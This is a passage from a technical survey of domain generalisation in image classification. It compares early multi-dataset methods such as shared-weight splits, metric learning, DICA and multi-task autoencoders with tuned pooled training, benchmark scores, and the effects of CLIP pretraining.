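Removing one direction eliminates a feature that is evidence for the object in two datasets and against it in the third. Removing two also discards the third feature, which had a positive weight in every dataset and may well be useful. So the choice of k is a trade-off, and the models alone aren't enough to determine the right value.

### The split inside neural networks

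*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* had already tried a low-rank split in 2017. It used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven categories, holding out one style at a time. The table compares its results with those of Piratla and colleagues on handwriting. Both experiments changed only the network's last layer.

| What was trained | New image style (2017) | New writers (2020) |
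|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 62.3% | 85.5% |
| Plain split into common and specific weights | 62.6% | 85.8% |
| Split with restrictions | 64.1% | 87.3% |

In both experiments, the original, unrestricted split added 0.3 points, and restricting it added another 1.5. The restriction was low rank in the 2017 test and mainly the perpendicular rule in the 2020 test. The matching gains are partly coincidence, since the 2017 average includes a fall of almost 3 points on cartoons when low rank was added. Still, neither experiment gives much support to the split without a restriction.

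The 2017 version of the plain split leaves out the C₁ term, and so does the neural version in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*. The neural version scored 72.0% on the original four datasets, against 71.2% for pooled training. Most of that gain came from PASCAL (68.1% against 65.4%), where the linear method had lost.

Pooled training is hard to beat when researchers retrain the whole network instead of only its last layer. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* reports 72.0% for pooled training on the original four datasets and 72.1% with a low-rank split in every layer. The split helped more on the four image styles, where it scored 69.2% against 67.1% for pooling. The paper's explanation is that the original four datasets, all photo collections, are too similar for the extra weights to be worth adding.

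Better networks have since raised the pooled score on the four photo collections further. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a score of 77.5% from earlier work for pooled training of a ResNet-50, and 74.5% from its own rerun. This 3-point difference between two runs of the same method is almost four times the 0.8 points by which the neural version of the shared-weights method had beaten pooling. Gains that small are hard to trust unless the same team ran both methods under the same conditions.

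### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Some methods for adapting large networks still use the additive split, but often for a different purpose. Takama and colleagues keep each dataset's own addition to the weights at test time, so their network has to be told which dataset a video comes from and can't handle a new dataset without changes.

Takama and colleagues' experiments do show that having many dataset-specific weights can lower accuracy on smaller datasets. They compared a network that had such weights only in its last block with one that had them in every layer, before imposing any separation between the shared and specific parts. The extra weights raised accuracy on Kinetics-400, the largest of the three datasets, from 58.1% to 61.1%, but lowered it by about 2 points on the two smaller ones, a drop they attribute to overfitting.

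A method for outlining structures in tissue images takes a different route to new data. *Advancing Cross-Organ Domain Generalization with Test-Time Style Transfer and Diversity Enhancement* (2025) credits Piratla and colleagues with the idea of a common and a specific part, but splits the image's features and not the model's weights. For features f with average μ and standard deviation σ across the image, the specific part is the pair (μ, σ) and the common part is

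$$f_c = \frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} .$$

The method then replaces μ and σ with a weighted combination of reference values and leaves f_c unchanged. Unlike a bias vector, μ and σ can be computed from a single new image. But this method makes a stronger assumption than the 2012 method, which learns from the data what is specific to each dataset. This one assumes in advance that the average and spread of the features are specific to each dataset and that everything else is shared. If the average also carries information about the tissue, the method will alter that information too.

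## Other early ways of learning from several datasets

Between 2010 and 2015, several research groups tried other ways of learning from differently biased datasets. Their methods learned a measure of distance between images, a new grouping of the images, or a new set of features, instead of splitting a classifier's weights.

### What a method sees in training

The methods also differ in the data they need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare learning problems by what a method sees in training and where it must work afterwards. Three of them matter here:

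| Problem | Seen in training | Where the model must work |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Labelled examples from several datasets | New examples from the same datasets |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples from one or more datasets, plus examples from the target dataset | The target dataset |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from several datasets | A dataset that contributed nothing to training |

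Domain adaptation uses examples from the target dataset, often without labels. A method can use these examples to measure how much the target's images differ from the training images. Domain generalisation has no target examples, so it must assume that whatever holds across the training datasets will also hold in the next one.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) uses blood tests to illustrate a practical drawback of adaptation. Experts label the cells in each patient's sample by type, and the mixture of cells varies between patients, so a hospital that relied on adaptation would have to retrain its classifier for every new patient.

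### Learning a distance

Kate Saenko and colleagues brought adaptation to object recognition in 2010, with photographs of office objects from Amazon's product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Their method learns a matrix M that defines the distance between two feature vectors,

$$d_M(x,x') = (x-x')^{\top} M\,(x-x').$$

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. The method learns M from pairs of images, one from each dataset, so that pairs of the same category are close together and pairs of different categories are far apart.

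Suppose the first feature describes an object's shape and the second its background. A new photograph of a car in a studio is (1, 0). The training set contains a car on a street, (1, 1), and a motorbike in a studio, (0, 0). Both are at an ordinary distance of 1 from the new photograph. If M gives the background a weight of 0.25, the car is at distance 0.25 and the motorbike is still at 1.

Chen Fang, Ye Xu and Daniel Rockmore applied the idea to domain generalisation in *Unbiased Metric Learning* (2013). They had no target images, so they compared the training datasets with one another. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz summarise it, the method learns a distance under which each image's neighbours share its category and come from all the training datasets. A LabelMe car should be closer to cars from Caltech-101 and SUN09 than to LabelMe chairs.

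Different training settings give different distances, and the researchers had to choose one for a dataset they had never seen. They typed the category names into an image search engine and kept the distance that did best on the results, although nobody had checked those labels. This assumes that the search results are more like the unseen dataset than the training datasets are. Search results have their own biases, such as the mugs with their handles on the right, and a distance that suits such mugs would do well on this test.

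The method also assumes that one matrix can reduce the influence of every category's biases at once. This is a problem if the background is misleading for cars but useful for boats.

### Finding hidden groups

All these methods rely on knowing which images belong together, and dataset boundaries are a poor guide to that. Hoffman, Kulis and colleagues (2012) point out in *Discovering Latent Domains for Multisource Domain Adaptation* that a web search for "person" returns close-ups of faces, whole figures, group shots and line drawings. They treat such a collection as a mixture of hidden domains and try to separate them.

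Ordinary clustering would mostly separate people from bicycles, since they differ more than a photograph and a drawing of the same thing. The method therefore clusters in two levels. It groups the images of each category into small clusters with centres μ_j, then groups the small clusters into domains with centres m_k, by minimising

$$\sum_i\sum_j Z^L_{ij}\,\|x_i-\mu_j\|^2 + \sum_j\sum_k Z^G_{jk}\,\|\mu_j-m_k\|^2 .$$

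Z^L_ij is 1 if image i belongs to small cluster j, and Z^G_jk is 1 if that cluster belongs to domain k. Each domain must contain exactly one small cluster from every category.

Suppose the first feature depends on the category and the second on the style, so that photographed bicycles lie at (0, 0), drawn bicycles at (0, 1), photographed people at (10, 0) and drawn people at (10, 1). Ordinary clustering into two groups separates the bicycles from the people, with a total squared distance to the group means of 1. Under the rule, each domain must contain both bicycles and people. Grouping by style then gives a total of 100 and the only other pairing gives 101, so the method separates the photographs from the drawings.

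Hoffman and colleagues looked for three domains in Bing search results for 30 categories, with 50 images per category. They named the groups they found cartoon images, cluttered scenes and product images, then adapted from these groups to a known target dataset.

Gong, Grauman and Sha sought groups that differ as much as possible. In *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation* (2013) they argue that dataset boundaries are a weak stand-in for the conditions that really alter images, such as lighting, pose, background and resolution. Their method assigns the images to K domains so as to maximise

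$$\sum_{k\neq k'} \|\bar\phi_k - \bar\phi_{k'}\|^2 ,$$

where φ̄_k is the average, over the images in domain k, of a richer set of features that a similarity function defines. Every domain must have the same mixture of categories as the whole collection, which again prevents the groups from simply being categories. To choose K, they train a classifier inside each domain and keep the number of domains that gives the best accuracy on held-back images. A very large K would leave too few images in each domain to learn from.

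Both methods could divide a mixed collection such as LAION into parts for the shared-weights method. But they need category labels, and they assume that every hidden domain contains every category. If a collection has drawings of people but none of bicycles, this assumption forces photographs of bicycles into the same domain as the drawn people. Using squared distance to a centre also favours compact groups, whereas viewpoint and lighting vary gradually.

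### Matching features across datasets

Muandet and colleagues looked for features whose distribution is the same in every dataset. Their method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), summarises dataset i by the average μ_i of its examples in a richer feature space, and measures how far the N datasets are apart by

$$V = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2 ,$$

where μ̄ is the average of the μ_i. For a suitable feature space, V is 0 only if all the datasets have the same distribution of x.

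A method that only made V small could succeed by throwing everything away. DICA therefore looks for a projection B that also keeps what x reveals about the label, by maximising

$$\frac{\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(B^\top L(L+n\varepsilon I)^{-1}K^2B\right)}{\mathrm{tr}\!\left(B^\top KQKB + B^\top KB\right)} .$$

K holds the similarities between all n training examples, L holds the similarities between their labels, and ε is a small constant. The numerator measures how well the projection keeps information about the label. In the denominator, the first term is the value of V after the projection, and the second keeps the projection simple. Q holds the weights that turn similarities into V. A standard matrix calculation gives the solution. Any ordinary classifier can then learn from the projected features, and projecting a new example requires only its similarities to the training examples.

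The method assumes that P(y | x) is stable across datasets, or changes smoothly as P(x) changes. This is reasonable for blood cells, because a cell's type depends on its chemistry. It is much less reasonable for photographs whose annotators defined "car" differently. Muandet and colleagues say it was unclear how to generalise to new domains in such cases. According to *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019), a later method, CIDG, was the first to allow both P(x) and P(y | x) to vary in classification tasks.

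Matching P(x) can also do harm when a category is much more common in one dataset than in another. Suppose that cars appear in 80% of the images in one dataset and 20% in another, and that one feature is 1 for cars and 0 for everything else. The feature averages 0.8 and 0.2, so V = 0.09. For a brightness feature that averages 0.6 and 0.4, V = 0.01. The term that matches the datasets therefore penalises the perfect car feature nine times as heavily, and only the numerator offsets this penalty. The same problem arises with data from hospitals that have very different rates of a disease.

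Muandet and colleagues trained on blood cells from ten patients and tested on cells from twenty others. With 1,000 cells per patient, DICA raised the accuracy of a pooled SVM from 93.6% to 94.2%, but with 100 cells it lowered the accuracy from 91.7% to 91.4%. On voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, DICA had the lowest average error of the methods they tried, but the difference was not statistically significant.

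They also proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new datasets than in training. Part of this limit shrinks only as the number of datasets grows, no matter how many examples each contains. Ten patients are therefore a small number of datasets, and a benchmark that holds out one of four photo datasets leaves only three for training.

### An autoencoder with one decoder per dataset

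An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Muhammad Ghifary and colleagues, whose 2015 paper also retested the shared-weights method, turned this into a way of relating datasets. For an image x, their multi-task autoencoder computes

$$h = \sigma(W^\top x), \qquad \hat x^{(l)} = \sigma(V_l^\top h),$$

where σ is a function that bends each number into a limited range. The encoder W is common to all datasets, and each dataset l has its own decoder V_l.

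Training has three steps:

1. Match each image with an image of the same category in every training dataset.
2. Encode the image and ask each decoder to reproduce the partner from its own dataset. The code of a Caltech-101 car has to yield a PASCAL car, a SUN09 car and the original Caltech-101 car.
3. Discard the decoders and use the encoder as the starting point for a classifier.

The decoders play much the same role as the bias vectors, since they can store what is typical of each dataset while the encoder keeps what all the decoders need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the datasets would ideally show the same objects under different conditions. The four photo collections do not, so each image is paired with an arbitrary image of the same category, which makes the training less informative. With a squared error, a decoder given a car does best by producing the average car of its dataset.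 The code then needs to contain little more than the category, so in practice the pairs mainly provide label information.

### Scores on four photo datasets

PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, restricted to the five categories from the 2012 experiments, became a standard benchmark often called VLCS. *Scatter Component Analysis* (2015), by the team behind the autoencoder, tests many early methods on VLCS using features from the sixth layer of a network trained on ImageNet. It also proposes its own method, SCA, which resembles DICA but favors features that separate the categories.

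The table shows accuracy on each dataset when it was left out of training. The autoencoder row comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's compilation of published results, and the last row shows their own result from pooled training of a larger network.

| Method | PASCAL | LabelMe | Caltech-101 | SUN09 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, nearest neighbour | 57.3% | 52.5% | 90.6% | 57.0% | 64.3% |
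| Pooled, linear SVM | 58.4% | 55.2% | 85.1% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Shared weights | 54.3% | 58.1% | 87.5% | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| Unbiased metric learning | 56.3% | 58.5% | 91.1% | 58.5% | 66.1% |
| DICA | 59.6% | 51.8% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| LRE-SVM | 60.6% | 59.7% | 88.1% | 54.9% | 65.8% |
| SCA | 64.4% | 59.6% | 88.9% | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| Multi-task autoencoder | 63.9% | 60.1% | 89.1% | 61.3% | 68.6% |
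| Pooled, tuned ResNet-50 (2020) | 76.4% | 63.3% | 97.6% | 72.2% | 77.4% |

The table omits the two methods that find hidden groups, because they adapt to a known target. The most closely related method is LRE-SVM (2014), which trains many small classifiers and pushes them towards a few common patterns, without using the dataset boundaries.

The shared-weights method does no better here than a pooled SVM, though it led by more than three points in the 2015 retest. Its four scores are the same in both papers, but the pooled SVM scores about four points higher in the later one, mostly because of gains on Caltech-101 and SUN09. That change in the baseline is as large as most of the differences between methods. The shared-weights method is also scored unusually. It has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category, and *Scatter Component Analysis* counts an answer as correct if the right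 category is among those accepted, even if others are accepted too.

The method did better when the training data were less varied. In three further tests that trained on two datasets and held out the other two, it averaged 59.1%, compared with 55.8% for the pooled SVM.

The retest chose the settings for unbiased metric learning by ordinary cross-validation on the training datasets, so the method's score gives little evidence about its special validation step. DICA came last. On Caltech-101 it scored 12 points below a simple nearest-neighbour rule, even though it used the same rule on its new features. SCA and the autoencoder did best among the early methods. The fairest comparison for the autoencoder is the pooled network with one hidden layer from the 2015 paper, which scored 65.5%, so the special training added about three points.

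A nearest-neighbour classifier trained and tested on the same dataset averages 76.0%. On LabelMe it scores only 63.7%, about the same as the ResNet-50 trained without LabelMe. Photographs that show several objects but have one label could explain why LabelMe scores stay low even when the classifier is trained on LabelMe.

### Pooled training, carefully tuned

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many reported gains came from weak baselines. They compared pooled training with eight specialized methods on seven benchmarks, giving every method the same network, the same image alterations and 20 randomly chosen settings. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

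On the four photo datasets, pooled training reached 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best result found in earlier papers. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, it scored 67.0%, and the best special method, CORAL, scored 67.2%. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of features across datasets.

They credit the strong baseline to a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work had used ResNet-18), careful tuning and strong image alterations. They randomly cropped and mirrored the images, changed their colours and turned some grey. These alterations weaken some of the regularities that capture bias creates, without requiring a record of which dataset each image came from.

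The study did not test the shared-weights method, unbiased metric learning, DICA or the autoencoder. It did test MMD, a neural-network method that matches features using the same kind of distance as DICA, and MMD scored 76.7% on the photo datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result does not refute earlier work, since some older methods might improve on pooled training if they had the same network and tuning.

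One special method, DANN, did beat pooled training on the photo datasets alone, scoring 78.7%, or 1.3 points more. It trains a network's features so that a second network cannot tell which dataset an image came from. On Office-Home, a benchmark of household and office objects, it scored about two points lower than pooled training.

### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has settings, such as λ in the shared-weights objective, and the usual way to choose them is to try several and keep the best on held-back data. In domain generalisation, there is no held-back data from the dataset that matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three substitutes:

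- **Training datasets.** Hold back some images from each training dataset and keep the settings that do best on them. This assumes that the unseen dataset resembles the training datasets.
- **Leave one out.** Hold out each training dataset in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average on the held-out ones. This assumes that the unseen dataset differs from the training datasets about as much as they differ from one another.
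- **Target data.** Choose on images from the unseen dataset. This breaks the rules of the problem, but gives an idea of what better choices could achieve.

| Settings chosen on | Pooled, seven benchmarks | Best special method | Pooled, photo datasets | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 67.0% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
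| Target data | 68.9% | 69.4% | 77.8% | 80.2% |

How the settings were chosen mattered more than the method. C-DANN, a variant of DANN that matches features within each category, scored 80.2% on the photo datasets when its settings were chosen using target data and 74.0% when they were chosen by leave-one-out. One disadvantage of leave-one-out is that with three training datasets, each trial model learns from only two.

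Colored MNIST, an artificial benchmark, shows how badly the choice can go wrong. It contains handwritten digits coloured red or green, and models must predict whether each digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one dataset, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

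A model trained on the first two datasets does best by following colour, which is right 85% of the time there. Testing on held-back images from these datasets also favours colour, as does training on one and testing on the other, because colour works in both. On the third dataset, pooled training scored 10%, far below chance, and every special method did about as badly when its settings were chosen using the training datasets. When settings were chosen using data from the third dataset, pooled training reached 30%, and IRM, which looks for features that call for the same best classifier in every dataset, reached 65%. So IRM could find a better model, but nothing in the training data showed which settings would produce it.

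Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. The web-image check of 2013 already provided such a way, although it depends on how well search results represent the unseen dataset. *Scatter Component Analysis* instead reduces the number of settings, because it warns that tuning many on the training datasets may worsen results on the target. It fixes the kernel width from the typical distance between images and leaves two settings to tune.

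### What pretraining changed

Every score in the table above comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, car, chair and dog, so the networks had seen such objects before the last stage of training, the only stage from which a dataset was held out. Much of the improvement from 64% to 77% for pooled training therefore comes from better networks that start from a large outside collection.

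CLIP took this much further, training on hundreds of millions of web images. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguished two ways in which the training data of such a model may already cover its test. In sample contamination, the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images. In domain contamination, it contains other images of the same kind, such as drawings when the test consists of drawings.

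Some of the same researchers had earlier removed the near-copies and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to answer the objection. But they later found that at least 6.4% of the cleaned collection, about 11 million images, still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions. Those images matter because CLIP networks trained only on photographs did badly on renditions.

The weakness was specific to renditions. On test sets of photographs, a network trained on photographs alone scored 2.7 points higher than one trained on an equally large random sample of web images. The four early datasets contain only photographs, and taking drawings out of the training data does not remove photographs that resemble theirs. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a pretrained model's success on these datasets depends on having trained on similar images.

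The objection is more serious for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants a program that recognises drawings can welcome a model that has seen millions of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already remarked that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a few labelled ones. But if the aim is to learn how a model will do on a kind of image that nobody collected, a good score on drawings is weak evidence.

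Even a very broad collection does not ensure that a model will work on new data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. Training on more styles improved results on new ones, but adding a style did not always help the model recognise categories it had never seen in that style. This shortfall was much smaller when the training data contained many styles and many other categories in the test style. Drawings of animals may therefore not be enough to teach a model to recognise drawn vehicles.

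The second reason is that training a broad model further on one dataset can bring back some of that dataset's bias. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets very different from ImageNet. The paper proposes testing pretrained models on more varied and difficult data, since they may have been trained on the standard benchmarks. It also argues that a model must learn to recognise a domain before it can ignore it, which is close to the reasoning behind the bias vectors of 2012.
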